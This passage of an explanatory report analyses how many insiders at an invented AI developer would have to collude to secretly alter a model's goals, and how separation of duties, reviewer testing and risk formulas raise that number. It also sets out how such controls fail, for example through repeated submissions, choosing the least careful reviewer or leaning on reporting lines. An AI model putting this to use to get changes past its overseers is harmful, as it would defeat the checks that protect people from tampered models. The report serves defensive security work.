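A developer can also guarantee a minimum without searching through groups by using mutual exclusion, which limits how many of a listed set of roles one person may hold. Suppose a route needs *n* roles, each carrying a different required permission, and nobody may hold more than *q* of them. Then *m* people can hold at most *m* × *q* of the roles between them. They need all *n* to complete the route, so *m* must be at least *n*/*q*, rounded up.

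Nobody at the invented developer holds more than two of the five duties on route 1. Five divided by two is 2.5, so the route takes at least three people, which matches the answer from the full search. The lower bound would be two people if the limit were three or four duties per person, and five people if it were one.

Li and colleagues work out the same relationship in reverse, to find what limit a developer should set. If nobody may hold *j* or more of the listed roles, each person can hold at most *j* − 1, so a group of *k* − 1 people can hold at most (*k* − 1)(*j* − 1). A list with one more role than that, or (*k* − 1)(*j* − 1) + 1 roles, guarantees that the task takes at least *k* people. Guaranteeing three people with at most two roles each therefore takes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5 roles. To guarantee four people under the same limit, the route would have to involve seven roles. If it involves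 only five, the developer could instead choose any four of them and let nobody hold more than one of the four.

Such a limit takes little computing to maintain, because when someone asks for a new role, the system has to count only that person's roles, whereas a full calculation has to consider everyone they might work with. Li and colleagues point out that people's roles change more often than anything else in an access system, so the saving can be large.

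But *n*/*q* is a lower limit, and the true minimum may be higher. In the earlier variation, Ben may no longer approve data and Eva may no longer release models. Ana, Chi and Gus still have two duties each, so the formula still gives a lower limit of three. But all three can launch runs, and a conspiracy needs only one person to do that. The other four duties each require a different person, so the true minimum is four.

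The limit can also forbid harmless arrangements. For example, one person might be allowed to write data, launch runs and sign off evaluations, while a second may only approve data and a third may only release models. The route needs all three people, but a limit of two duties each would forbid this arrangement because the first person has three. Li and colleagues prove that this kind of mismatch is usually unavoidable. Limits on roles can match a policy exactly only when the policy requires two people, or as many people as there are roles.

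A more serious problem arises when roles and permissions don't match one to one. If a single "research lead" role carries every permission on a route, anyone with that role can complete the route alone, so the threshold is one even if the developer enforces its limits on combining roles. Kuhn studied a stricter rule for overlapping roles, under which, if two roles are mutually exclusive, no third role may include a permission that belongs to either of them.

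Even checking whether a set of limits achieves its purpose is hard in the worst case. Li and colleagues show that the check is coNP-complete even if the limits only forbid certain pairs of roles and the aim is only to stop one person from having every permission. They call the result surprising because designers of access systems had relied on such limits for years without questioning them. They don't conclude that the limits are useless. A developer has to repeat the check only when it changes what a role can do, and programs for solving logic problems handle many such checks well in practice.

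### The lowest of three routes

Li and colleagues consider an access system safe under several policies only if it satisfies every one. Similarly, a collusion threshold must hold for every route, and the invented developer has two more routes to consider.

Route 2 changes the deployed model's instructions (its system prompt). This requires an edit, which Fay or Gus can make, and an approval, which Gus or Eva can give. Gus can do both, so this route takes one person. Once the no-self-approval rule covers these instructions, the minimum rises to two, because Gus needs either Eva to approve his edit or Fay to write one for him to approve. Fay and Eva could also do it without him.

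A program that left out redundant people would give the wrong answer here. Gus holds every route 2 permission that Fay and Eva hold, so the program would drop them both. With self-approval banned, it would then find that nobody could complete the route, when any two of the three could. Under a dynamic rule, the calculation has to assign each step to a particular person and check that the assignment obeys the rule, not just add up everyone's permissions.

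Route 3 goes through the permission system, which Gus administers alone. He can change who has access and what the rules are, so he could give himself all five permissions on route 1 and switch off the ban on self-approval. The ban on route 2 is therefore easy to get around as long as he has sole control of the system. If the developer requires Gus's manager, Kim, to co-sign every change, route 3 takes two people, provided that Kim reads what she signs and that a manager and her subordinate count as two separate people.

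Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it. In the last row, the developer also limits each person to one duty on route 1. Ana writes data, Ben and Chi approve it, Gus launches runs, Dev and Eva sign off evaluations, and Fay releases models.

| Latest change | Route 1: training data | Route 2: model's instructions | Route 3: permission system | Overall threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
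| None | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No self-approval | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Kim co-signs permission changes | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| One duty each on route 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The overall threshold rises from one person to two only if the developer both bans self-approval and requires Kim's co-signature. The ban alone leaves the other route open to one person. If the developer required only the co-signature, Gus could still edit the instructions and approve the edit himself.

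The last change is probably the most disruptive, because several people lose part of their job and some duties can't be done when the only person able to do them is away. It makes route 1 much harder to complete but doesn't change the overall threshold. If the developer had started with this change, its threshold would have stayed at one.

To raise the overall threshold to three, this developer would have to add a required step to both route 2 and route 3. Each route needs only two permissions, so it can't take more than two people, however well the developer divides duties. The overall threshold can't be higher than the number of permissions on the shortest route, so an assessor can check that number before calculating anything else.

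Listing the groups that can complete the easiest routes also helps. After all the changes in the table, four pairs of people could still change this model's goals: Fay and Gus, Fay and Eva, Gus and Eva, or Gus and Kim. Gus is in three of the four. If he gave up his permissions on the model's instructions and only administered the permission system, two pairs would remain: Fay and Eva, or Gus and Kim. The threshold would still be two, but someone looking for an accomplice would have fewer people to choose from.

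## Adjusting for shared teams and reporting lines

The invented developer's threshold rose to two partly because Kim now co-signs every change Gus makes to the permission system. But Kim is Gus's manager, so if she wanted to change the model's goals, she could tell him to grant the access she needed and then sign the request herself. The records would show that two people agreed, even though Gus had little choice.

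The calculation so far assumes that each participant is a separate obstacle, someone the plotters have to find, persuade and trust not to report them. Three people under one manager are not separate obstacles, because the manager can approach all of them without arousing suspicion, has some power over their careers, and is probably the person they would take their doubts to. An assessor therefore also needs a count that treats everyone under the same manager as one participant.

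### Four ways to lose independence

Sometimes one person holds roles in two teams. Suppose a rule requires one signature from Kim's team and one from Jun's, and Gus, who is on Kim's team, spends two days a week working for Jun. He might be able to give both signatures without persuading anyone. To catch this, the assessor has to count named people rather than job titles.

A manager may also be able to give subordinates orders or reassign them. An order works only if the subordinate knowingly goes along with it or doesn't understand its purpose. If the subordinate refuses, the manager could move them to another project and give the job to someone more willing. A manager who decides who holds a permission is therefore close to holding it herself, although reassigning people takes time and leaves a record.

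Control over pay and promotion is a weaker form of power. The subordinate keeps the permission and can say no, but they may lose a bonus or a career for refusing. This power doesn't always follow reporting lines, so the organisation chart won't show all of it. A senior researcher on a promotion committee has some power over people in other teams, as does a manager over a supplier whose contract she can end. The assessor therefore has to ask who decides each permission holder's pay, promotion or contract renewal.

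People can be loyal to someone who has no formal power over them. If Kim hired Eva, and Eva later moved to Jun's team, Eva may still feel that she owes Kim her career. The hiring records might show this connection, but the permission records and current organisation chart would not.

### Counting teams and executives

The team-level threshold is the smallest number of separately managed teams that together hold every permission a route needs. To find it, the assessor groups everyone under the same head, treats each group as holding all its members' permissions, and counts again. The executive-level count works the same way, but groups everyone under the same executive.

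At the invented developer, Ana, Ben and Chi report to Ivo, Dev and Eva report to Jun, and Fay and Gus report to Kim. All three heads report to Lee, who runs the company. After the earlier fixes, route 1 (the training data) requires five people across all three teams. But Fay and Gus can complete route 2 (the model's instructions), and Gus and Kim can complete route 3 (the permission system), so the overall threshold is two people but only one team.

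Because of the no-self-approval rule, a program that treats Kim's team as one person will wrongly rule out an edit that Fay writes and Gus approves. It is safer to list the groups of people who can complete the route under the rules, then count the teams in each group. The list has to include groups larger than the minimum, because three people from one team give a lower team count than two people from different teams.

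The developer can fix this by requiring the second signature on both routes to come from Jun's team. Eva becomes the only person who can approve changes to the model's instructions, and Jun replaces Kim as co-signer for permission changes. Three pairs can still change the model's goals: Fay and Eva, Gus and Eva, or Gus and Jun. Each pair spans two teams, so the threshold is now two people and two teams.

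An assessor who counted only people would see no improvement from this fix. Its drawback is that Jun, unlike Kim, may not know Gus's work well enough to recognise a suspicious request. A co-signer who can't recognise one is an unwitting helper and adds nothing to either count.

At the executive level, the count is still one because Lee is in charge of all three heads. Moving duties between Ivo, Jun and Kim can't change that. The count rises to two only when every route requires someone Lee can't direct or dismiss. An outside auditor wouldn't qualify if Lee could cancel the auditor's contract.

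Suppose the board appoints Noor, whom only the board can direct or dismiss, and the developer also requires her signature on routes 2 and 3. Lee could still use route 1, so the overall executive-level count stays at one until Noor must also approve the training data. Each cell in the table gives the number of people, teams and separate executive-level groups, in that order. Noor counts as her own team.

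| Arrangement | Route 1: training data | Route 2: model's instructions | Route 3: permission system | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the earlier fixes | 5 / 3 / 1 | 2 / 1 / 1 | 2 / 1 / 1 | 2 / 1 / 1 |
| Second signatures from Jun's team | 5 / 3 / 1 | 2 / 2 / 1 | 2 / 2 / 1 | 2 / 2 / 1 |
| Noor also signs on routes 2 and 3 | 5 / 3 / 1 | 3 / 3 / 2 | 3 / 3 / 2 | 3 / 3 / 1 |
| Noor also signs on route 1 | 6 / 4 / 2 | 3 / 3 / 2 | 3 / 3 / 2 | 3 / 3 / 2 |

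Security advice often specifies only a number of people. Banerjee and Aarne recommend multi-party authorisation for changing datasets, updating data filters and deploying models. Two people in the same team could provide that authorisation. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest dividing work on the filters between teams so that no insider understands the whole pipeline, but warn that this could make the filters worse and concentrate power in the few researchers who understand the whole pipeline. If one manager runs all the filter teams, dividing the work doesn't raise the team-level threshold.

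### The same problem in Bitcoin

Blockchain researchers use a similar measure, the Nakamoto coefficient, which also falls when they take account of shared control. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together. In Bitcoin, anyone with more than half of the computing power can spend the same coins twice. The coefficient is the smallest number of parties who together control a majority. If *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on are the parties' shares, from largest to smallest, it is the smallest *k* for which *s*₁ + … + *s*ₖ is more than 0.5. *Are Crypto Ecosystems (De)centralizing?* (2025) credits the measure to Srinivasan and Lee, who introduced it in 2017.

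The smallest number of parties that together hold more than half of the computing power is easier to calculate than a collusion threshold, because units of computing power are interchangeable. The analyst adds up the largest shares until they pass half. Permissions can't be added up this way, since a hundred people who can only write training data still can't release a model.

The difficulty is deciding who counts as one party. Suppose five mining pools (groups of miners who combine their computing power) have 25%, 20%, 20%, 20% and 15% of the total. A majority requires three of them. If one company owns two of the 20% pools, it has 40%, and the company and the largest pool together have a majority. The coefficient falls from three to two, although the computers still have the same owners.

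In *SoK*, Ovezik, Karakostas and colleagues (2025) reviewed 20 studies that measured decentralisation and found that 13 made no attempt to link resources under the same control. They concluded that these studies probably overestimated decentralisation. In their own analysis, they accounted for acquisitions, so they credited blocks from the mining pool BTC.com to BIT Mining after BIT Mining bought the pool.

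Shared control can also exist without a known acquisition. mainnet.observer's *AntPool & Friends* lists 11 pools that analysts assume act as one group, and estimates that the group controlled about 40% of Bitcoin's computing power in May 2024. One partner with slightly more than 10% would have given the group a majority, so the coefficient is two. D-Central's *Bitcoin Mining Pool Centralization*, a vendor's tracker that counts 23 pools separately, gives a coefficient of three. The two figures cover different periods, so the difference between them doesn't isolate the effect of merging pools.

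*From Concept to Measurement* (2025) warns that the coefficient can depend on whether the analyst counts machines, pools, operators or ultimate owners. A collusion threshold similarly depends on whether the assessor counts people, teams or executives, so it makes sense to report all three. Ovezik and colleagues note that analysts could reasonably treat a pool as one party or as many individual miners. Miners can leave a pool whose conduct they dislike, much as employees can refuse an order, so merging people into one party can go too far.

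### How often do subordinates obey?

Counting a team as one person assumes that its members will do whatever their manager says, which understates the threshold because any of them could refuse. Counting them separately overstates it because some would obey. The true threshold for route 2 under the original arrangement is therefore between one and two.

An experiment with 77 management accountants suggests that neither extreme is realistic. In *The Effect of Obedience Pressure and Perceived Responsibility* (2006), Davis, DeZoort and Kopp studied how accountants responded when an immediate superior pressured them to pad a budget so that its targets were easier to meet. Almost half did so, even though company policy explicitly forbade it. Most participants considered the padding unfair, unjust or contrary to their duties, so many of those who complied probably knew that they were doing something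 wrong. Those who complied also felt less responsible for the decision than those who refused.

If Fay and Gus each had an even chance of obeying Kim, and decided independently, both would obey one time in four. With four subordinates, the chance that all of them would obey would be one in sixteen. But they might not decide independently, since Fay may be more willing once she knows that Gus has agreed. Secretly changing a model's goals is also a much more serious offence than padding a budget, so people should be more likely to refuse. On the other hand, a real manager can threaten someone's job, which may make them more likely to obey.

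Gus could also refuse without telling anyone, and Kim could then try someone else. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a subordinate isn't a fully independent participant, but it doesn't show what fraction of a person to subtract, so reporting "two people, one team" is more honest than reporting a threshold of 1.5.

Merging by reporting lines can still leave the count too high, because people can be loyal to someone outside their own reporting line. Under the revised arrangement, Fay and Eva are on different teams, but if Eva is still loyal to Kim, both might do what Kim wants. The assessor can test this by moving Eva into Kim's group and counting again, which brings route 2 back to one group. Doing this for every possible friendship would soon merge the whole company, so it helps to know which relationships matter most.

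### Appointees and old friends

The best evidence on this comes from research on financial fraud. *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Fraud* (Khanna, Kim and Lu, 2015) covers 2,736 companies from 1996 to 2006 and includes 309 frauds in which the chief executive was a named respondent. Close relationships among top executives could plausibly make fraud more or less likely. Colleagues might help with a fraud or keep quiet about it, but a chief executive who knows them well might also notice their wrongdoing sooner.

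For each company, the researchers measured what share of the top four executives below the chief executive, and what share of the board, had been appointed during that chief executive's tenure. Both shares grow over time, so the researchers controlled for the length of that tenure. Undetected frauds don't appear in any database, so they used a statistical model that estimates the chance of committing fraud separately from the chance of being caught.

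Companies with larger shares of appointees were more likely to commit fraud and less likely to be caught. Their frauds took longer to detect, and the chief executive was less likely to be forced out afterwards. Having worked or studied together, or having belonged to the same social organisations, had no significant effect. Khanna and colleagues suggest that people feel loyal to whoever gave them their position, while a shared background creates less loyalty and may make colleagues competitive.

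The evidence on shared history is less settled than this result implies. In *CEO-Director Connections and Corporate Fraud*, Chidambaran, Kedia and Prabhala (2010) used American enforcement cases from 2000 to 2006 and found a significant relationship between fraud and chief executives' connections to directors. The nature of the relationship depended on the kind of institution the connection came from.

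Neither study could assign appointees at random, so a chief executive who already intended to commit fraud may have chosen compliant colleagues as part of the plan. Whether or not that happened, an assessor should be wary of a leader surrounded by their own appointees. If Lee appointed two of the three team heads, Jun and Kim, but inherited Ivo, then Ivo's signature is probably a better safeguard against collusion than Jun's. This comparison is less useful at a young company whose founder still runs it, because the founder may have appointed everyone.

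### Requiring particular kinds of people

A rule that requires two people doesn't stop Fay and Gus. *Beyond Separation of Duty* (Li, Wang and Tripunitara, 2005) introduced an algebra for rules about how many people must take part and what kinds of people they must be. In this algebra, a role is any named set of people, so a team can be a role. Four operators combine the requirements.

| Rule | What it requires |
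|---|---|
| A ⊔ B | Either A or B |
| A ⊓ B | The same people must meet both A and B |
| A ⊙ B | Both A and B, though one person may meet both |
| A ⊗ B | Both A and B, met by different people |

"All" stands for everyone at the company, so All ⊗ All means any two people, which Fay and Gus satisfy. If *K* is Kim's team and *J* is Jun's, *K* ⊗ *J* requires one person from each, which rules out Fay and Gus. If *I* is Ivo's team, the developer can require one person from each of any two of the three teams by writing (*I* ⊗ *J*) ⊔ (*I* ⊗ *K*) ⊔ (*J* ⊗ *K*).

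The choice between ⊙ and ⊗ can greatly change the number of people required. In the 2005 paper, Li and colleagues give the example of a company that needs two clerks to prepare and issue a cheque. It also needs approval from either two managers, one manager and one supervisor, or three supervisors. If ⊗ joins the two requirements, the cheque takes at least four people. If ⊙ joins them, it could take only two, provided both are managers as well as clerks.

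The developer can work out these minimums from the rule alone, without staff records. For ⊗, the minimum is the sum of the two parts' minimums; for ⊙, it is the larger of the two, and for ⊔, the smaller. Here each part needs at least two people, so ⊗ gives four and ⊙ gives two. To find out whether it follows the rule in practice, the developer then has to check that every group with all the permissions on a route satisfies the rule. Like the search for the smallest group, this check is hard in the worst case.

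Even *K* ⊗ *J* fails if Gus also works part-time for Jun, because Fay can count as the person from Kim's team and Gus as the person from Jun's. Li and Wang's later journal version of *Beyond Separation of Duty* adds a symbol for "not", which solves the problem. The rule *K* ⊗ (*J* ⊓ ¬*K*) requires the second person to be in Jun's team but not Kim's. Similarly, if *L* contains Lee and everyone Lee can direct or dismiss, All ⊗ ¬*L* requires someone outside Lee's control.

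Li and Wang also added a way to specify that everyone involved must meet a requirement, such as being a vetted employee. Only dynamic enforcement can guarantee this, because a group that already holds every permission can always let an unqualified person join.

Rules like these can deal with dual roles and reporting lines using information the company already has. For loyalty and control over pay, someone first has to work out which people are affected. If the assessor learns that Kim hired Eva, the rule for the second signature can exclude Eva by name, as *J* ⊓ ¬{Eva}. The developer would then have to give Dev or Jun permission to approve changes to the model's instructions, because Eva is the only person in Jun's team who has that permission.

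## Testing whether a second person stops a bad change

If the invented developer requires Dev to approve changes to the model's instructions, Fay can't make a bad change without getting it past someone in another team. Dev might agree to help her, in which case the threshold of two was correct, though it may have given less protection than the developer hoped. Or he might approve the change without reading it, in which case the effective threshold was one.

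Most of the evidence on whether a second person will join in wrongdoing comes from laboratory games in which people can cheat for money. These games don't measure how often an engineer would help a colleague tamper with a model, but they suggest what makes a second person more or less likely to go along.

### When the second person joins in

Anti-corruption bodies often recommend the four-eyes principle, which requires at least two people to take part in a decision. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested it on 192 participants in Munich. One player could send a bribe to an official, who could reject it or keep it. An official who kept the bribe then chose whether to return the favour. Returning the favour cost the official 4 units, earned the briber 16, and took 24 from other participants or from a donation to Doctors without Borders. The same players met for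 ten rounds. In some sessions two officials decided together, and either could veto the deal.

Corrupt deals succeeded 25% of the time with one official and 47% of the time with two. If two officials each independently went along 25% of the time, both would go along only about 6% of the time. Even when the two officials had to split the bribe, 42% of deals succeeded.

Officials who at first opposed a deal often gave up their veto. When two officials disagreed, they saw each other's choice and decided again, and if they still disagreed, they had a minute to exchange messages. Initial disagreements ended in a corrupt deal 73% of the time among pairs who didn't have to split the bribe, and 53% of the time among pairs who did. About 12% of the statements in their messages mentioned the harm to others, while more than half were about how to keep the bribes coming. The sample was small, with 28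 pairs of officials in total.

Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, put the second person on the briber's side instead. The extra person made no difference when people played the game once, but reduced bribes when they played it repeatedly.

Whether the two people can talk may explain the different results. Horten (2018), in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, points out that Schikora's officials could exchange messages and Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch's bribers could not. Horten then ran a bribery game with 177 people. Both officials accepted the bribe in 25% of cases without a chat and in 41% with a 30-second chat. The chat made the two officials more likely to choose the same thing, whether accepting or refusing, but hardly changed how often an individual official accepted (50% without it and 52% with it).

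This was a student's seminar paper, the players got snacks rather than cash, and the statistical test treated repeated choices by the same people as independent. But other researchers have also found that talking matters. CIBP's *Communication increases collaborative corruption*, a summary from a Danish research centre, describes two experiments in which partners who talked were more dishonest together, even if they only chatted about unrelated things. Krasteva (2025), in *What Do You Recommend?*, suggests this is because honest team members are more likely than dishonest ones to adjust to what they think their teammates do and expect.

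Suppose each of two reviewers would help with a plot 5% of the time. Both will help one time in 400 if they decide independently, but could help as often as one time in 20 if they always agree. The collusion threshold is the same in both cases, so a developer can't judge from it alone how hard it would be to recruit the people needed.

### What the partner stands to gain

A second person may also cheat because the rewards depend on both people. Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, put 280 people in Germany into pairs. The first player rolled a die and reported the number, then the second did the same, and nobody else could check the rolls. If the reported numbers matched, each player earned that many euros. Otherwise, neither earned anything. Honest pairs would match in about 3.3 of 20 rounds on average, but these pairs reported matches in 16.3. People who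 played both parts alone reported matches in 11.0.

The second player is a little like a reviewer, because the pair profits only if that player confirms the first player's number. When the second player earned one euro whatever happened, reported matches fell to 8.3 out of 20. So some people lied to benefit a partner even when they had nothing to gain.

Later experiments found less cheating. *Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) combined data from 123 experimental conditions and 10,923 participants. In versions of the dice game that paid both players equally, second players reported matches 52% of the time on average, compared with 82% in Weisel and Shalvi's main experiment. Second players still responded to their partners. If the first player reported a six every time, 68% of second players reported a match every time, compared with 26% otherwise.

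Across all the games, Leib and colleagues found no significant difference in lying between groups whose members earned the same amount from a lie and those whose members earned different amounts. Paying reviewers a flat amount could still help, because the second category also includes partners who earned extra for a lie. Groups of three didn't lie significantly less than groups of two, so there is little reason to assume that a third person will object.

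The choice of person may matter more. Leib and colleagues describe an experiment by Gross and De Dreu, who tested whether people tended to follow rules and then paired similar people. On a scale where 0% is honesty and 100% is the largest possible gain from lying, pairs of rule-followers scored 16% and pairs of rule-breakers scored 41%.

### From student games to training teams

People at an AI developer might cheat less than people in these games, for several reasons. The stakes in the games were small, and Leib and colleagues included only experiments in which nobody could catch or punish the liars. They found that groups in laboratories took 47% of the possible gain from lying, while groups in field settings took 13%, possibly because people who sign up for paid experiments care more about the money. Groups also lied less when it hurt other participants or a charity than when it hurt only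 the experimenter's budget, and someone who tampers with a model could hurt far more people.

The games also differ from a developer in that they provided the accomplice. Schikora's officials both saw the bribe at the same time, and a reluctant one could veto the deal but couldn't report anyone. At a developer, Fay would have to ask Dev, who might immediately report the request to security. Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws*, ran an experiment with 2,506 people in nine countries and found that bribery fell substantially when a monitor was present. They attribute the fall to people expecting the monitor to expose them. A second person who can report a bad request is therefore probably a better safeguard than one who can only refuse it.

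On the other hand, colleagues have much more than a minute to persuade each other, and they may share loyalties or political beliefs that no laboratory game reproduces. It would be a mistake to take Schikora's 47% as the chance that a reviewer at an AI developer is corrupt, or to multiply two small probabilities and assume that a plot between close colleagues is almost impossible.

### When the second person does not look

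Fay doesn't need to persuade Dev if he approves her changes without reading them. He may be busy, or trust her, or assume that someone else has checked. Careful checking can also make a person unpopular, which gives a reviewer who wants to be liked a reason not to look too closely. Karg, Kim and colleagues (2022) gave participants a task on which they could cheat for money, and assigned each of them a leader who could check their reports. Participants saw leaders who checked less often as more moral, trustworthy and competent. They did so only when the cheating didn't come at the leader's expense, so their views may partly have reflected gratitude from people who wanted to cheat.

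Reviewers can miss problems even when they look for them. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Anne Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to examine a small web application with seven known security flaws. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers didn't necessarily do better.

Those developers knew they were looking for security flaws, and the application was small. A reviewer at an AI developer has to spot a bad change among many ordinary ones, and its author may have worked hard to make it look innocent. Each example in tampered training data might look harmless by itself, and the problem might appear only after the model has learned from thousands of them. Detection rates for ordinary code therefore probably overestimate how often reviewers would catch deliberate tampering.

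AI-written code may make this worse by giving reviewers more to read. If an engineer's agents produce five times as many changes and the reviewers' hours stay the same, each change gets, on average, a fifth of the review time. A developer should measure the detection rate separately for AI-written changes, because a rate measured when people wrote all the code may no longer apply.

Adding another reviewer to stop bad changes can backfire. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan argued that extra guards at nuclear sites can reduce security in three ways. Any added guard could be an insider working against the site. Guards may also relax because they expect the others to stay alert, and an organisation that feels safer may take more risks.

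Hiring another reviewer can't lower the nominal threshold if the developer requires her signature as well as Dev's. If she can sign instead of Dev, Fay has one more person whom she could recruit or who might sign the change without reading it. In both cases, Dev may skim a change because he knows the new reviewer will read it, while she assumes that he has read it.

### Correcting the threshold for careless review

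Let *c* be the probability that a reviewer stops a bad change when nobody has recruited them. A route that needs one author and one reviewer has a nominal threshold of two, but the author can complete it alone in a fraction 1 − *c* of attempts, where the effective threshold is one. That fraction is 70% if *c* = 0.3 and 10% if *c* = 0.9.

*c* can be as low as 0.3 even if reviewers aren't terrible. Suppose a reviewer reads half of the changes properly, recognises 80% of the bad ones they read, and refuses 75% of those, accepting an innocent explanation for the rest. Then *c* is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.3. If the three rates were equal, each would have to be about 97% for *c* to reach 0.9.

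These figures are for a single attempt. If Dev rejects a bad change and treats it as an honest mistake, Fay can try again. The chance that at least one of *m* independent attempts gets through is 1 − *c*^*m*. Even with *c* = 0.9, seven attempts give her about a 52% chance.

What happens after a rejection therefore matters as much as the rejection itself. Let *r* be the probability that a rejected attempt exposes its author and ends the plot. Each attempt succeeds with probability 1 − *c*, exposes the author with probability *cr*, and otherwise leaves the author free to try again. An author who keeps trying until they succeed or are exposed will succeed with probability (1 − *c*) / (1 − *c* + *cr*).

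| | *c* = 0.3 | *c* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 70% | 10% |
| Up to three attempts, no exposure | 97% | 27% |
| Unlimited attempts, half of rejections expose the author | 82% | 18% |
| Unlimited attempts, one in ten rejections exposes the author | 96% | 53% |

In the last row, the reviewer stops nine out of ten bad changes, but an author who keeps trying still has a better than even chance of getting one through. A developer could lower that chance by investigating more of the changes its reviewers reject, even if the reviewers get no better at catching bad ones.

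By the same arithmetic, adding a second reviewer can make things worse. One reviewer with *c* = 0.9 misses 10% of bad changes. If adding a second makes both less careful, so that each stops only 60%, together they miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. The pair does better than the original reviewer only if each still stops more than about 68%. This assumes that they miss changes independently. If both rely on the same summary, they will tend to miss the same changes, so each would need to stop a larger share.

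An average threshold, such as 1.9 for *c* = 0.9, would hide the 10% chance that Fay needs no accomplice. The wording "two on paper, with a 10% chance per attempt that one is enough" is clumsier but more useful.

Averaging across reviewers is also misleading. Suppose Eva stops 90% of bad changes to the model's instructions, while Jun, who doesn't know Gus's work well, stops 30% of Gus's improper requests for access. Their average is 60%, but Gus will go to Jun, so he has a 70% chance of succeeding alone. The same problem arises within a team if authors can choose their reviewers, because a dishonest author will choose the least careful one. The relevant figure is the lowest *c* an author can arrange to face for the kind of change they want to make. The kind of change matters because a reviewer who catches nearly every bug might miss almost all doctored training examples.

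### Tests a developer can run on its reviewers

The most direct way to estimate *c* is to plant harmless errors and count how many the reviewers stop. The errors should resemble the changes the developer is worried about, such as a few training examples that consistently favour a made-up company, or a request for slightly more access than a job needs. Someone outside the review team has to keep any planted error the reviewers miss out of real training runs. That person should also have a list of the errors before anyone submits them. Otherwise, an insider whose bad change was discovered could claim that it was a test.

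A small test gives only a rough estimate. If reviewers stop 18 of 20 planted errors, the estimate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. If they stop 90 of 100, the interval narrows to between 82% and 95%. Reviewers can know that the tests exist, as long as they can't tell which changes are tests. Knowing this may make them more careful, so the developer has to keep testing for the measured rate to stay accurate.

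Approval times are easier to collect, because the review system probably records them already. Suppose a reviewer gets a batch of 1,000 conversations and needs about 30 seconds to read each one. Reading the whole batch would take more than eight hours. A reviewer who approves it after 20 minutes can have read at most 40 conversations. If ten of the 1,000 are doctored and the reviewer picks at random, the chance of seeing even one is about a third, so *c* can't be much above 0.3 without help from software. Long times are less informative, since someone can leave a file open over lunch. A short time doesn't always mean a careless review, since the reviewer may have already read a draft.

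The share of requests that reviewers refuse is also useful, if the developer counts requests sent back for correction as refusals. A reviewer who has approved 1,000 requests in a row may have received only good ones or may not be reading them. The developer can find out by rechecking a sample of approved requests. Suppose reviewers rightly refused four of 1,000 requests, and later checks find 16 more that they should have refused. The reviewers caught at most four out of 20, or 20%, and the true rate is lower if the later checks also missed some. A target for refusals would ruin the measure, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting harmless requests.

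All three tests measure whether reviewers look at changes, but a reviewer who scores perfectly might still knowingly approve a bad change for a friend. A developer can learn something about this risk by telling staff that it runs staged requests, then occasionally having someone ask a reviewer to approve a change that plainly breaks the rules. It should record whether the reviewer approves, refuses, or refuses and reports the request. People will probably behave better in an exercise than they would for a friend, so a good result is only weak evidence that they would refuse a real request. But if most reviewers refuse and tell nobody, a real conspirator could keep asking until someone agreed.

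## Setting a target for ordinary insiders

A developer that has measured its threshold still has to decide whether it is high enough. This is easiest to calculate when potential conspirators are rare and unconnected, such as an engineer with a grudge and a tester on another team who would take a bribe. A plot is then possible only if such people happen to hold the right permissions.

### The chance that the right people exist

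Suppose a route requires several separate duties, and duty *i* has *n*ᵢ holders. Let *p* be the probability that any one holder is corruptible, meaning that they would knowingly help to change the model's goals. All the holders of duty *i* are honest with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*ᵢ, so at least one is corruptible with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*ᵢ. The plot needs someone in every duty. If each person holds only one duty and people are corruptible independently of each other, the chance that a full set of conspirators exists is the product over all the duties:

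*P* = ∏ᵢ [1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*ᵢ]

With *p* = 1% and four holders per duty, each duty has a 3.9% chance of having at least one corruptible holder. The chance that every duty has one is 3.9% squared, or about 1.6 in 1,000, for two duties, about 6 in 100,000 for three, and about 1 in 10 million for five.

The 1% is a guess. Nobody has measured what share of AI engineers would join such a plot, and the answer presumably depends on what the plot is for. The results for a lower and a higher guess, again with four holders per duty, are very different:

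| Chance that a given holder is corruptible | Two duties | Three duties | Five duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6 in 100,000 | 6 in 100 million | 1 in a trillion |
| 1% | 1.6 in 1,000 | 6 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 5% | 3.4 in 100 | 6 in 1,000 | 2 in 10,000 |

The guesses for *p* differ by a factor of 50, but the results for five duties differ by a factor of about 200 million. A tiny probability from this formula is therefore less reliable than a moderate one.

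When *p* is uncertain, it is safer to calculate the risk for each plausible rate and then average the results than to use an average value of *p*, which can understate the risk. Suppose an assessor thinks that 0.1% and 5% are equally likely to be the true rate. The average rate, 2.55%, gives a risk of about 0.9 in 1,000 for three duties. Averaging the risks for the two rates gives 3.2 in 1,000, because nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that the true rate is 5%.

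The formula also fails if people hold more than one duty. If the same four people hold both duties on a route, one corruptible person is enough, and the chance goes back up from 1.6 in 1,000 to 3.9%. Where duties overlap, the assessor can list the smallest groups able to complete the route and multiply their number by *p* to the power of the group size. This slightly overestimates the chance that one of those groups is entirely corruptible. Once the invented developer requires second signatures from Jun's team, three pairs can change the model's goals, so the chance is about 3 × 0.01², or 3 in 10,000. Two duties with four holders each allow 16 pairs, which is why the risk there is five times as high. (A deputy for either duty would add four more pairs.)

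Staff turnover also increases the number of holders. If all four holders of each duty are replaced once during the relevant period, eight people will have held each duty, and the two-duty figure rises from 1.6 in 1,000 to about 6 in 1,000.

Even if a full set of corruptible people exists, they have to find one another, and approaching the wrong colleague could end the plot. *P* is therefore probably too high for unconnected insiders. Careless review biases *P* in the opposite direction, because the plot then needs fewer conspirators.

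### From a tolerable risk to a number of people

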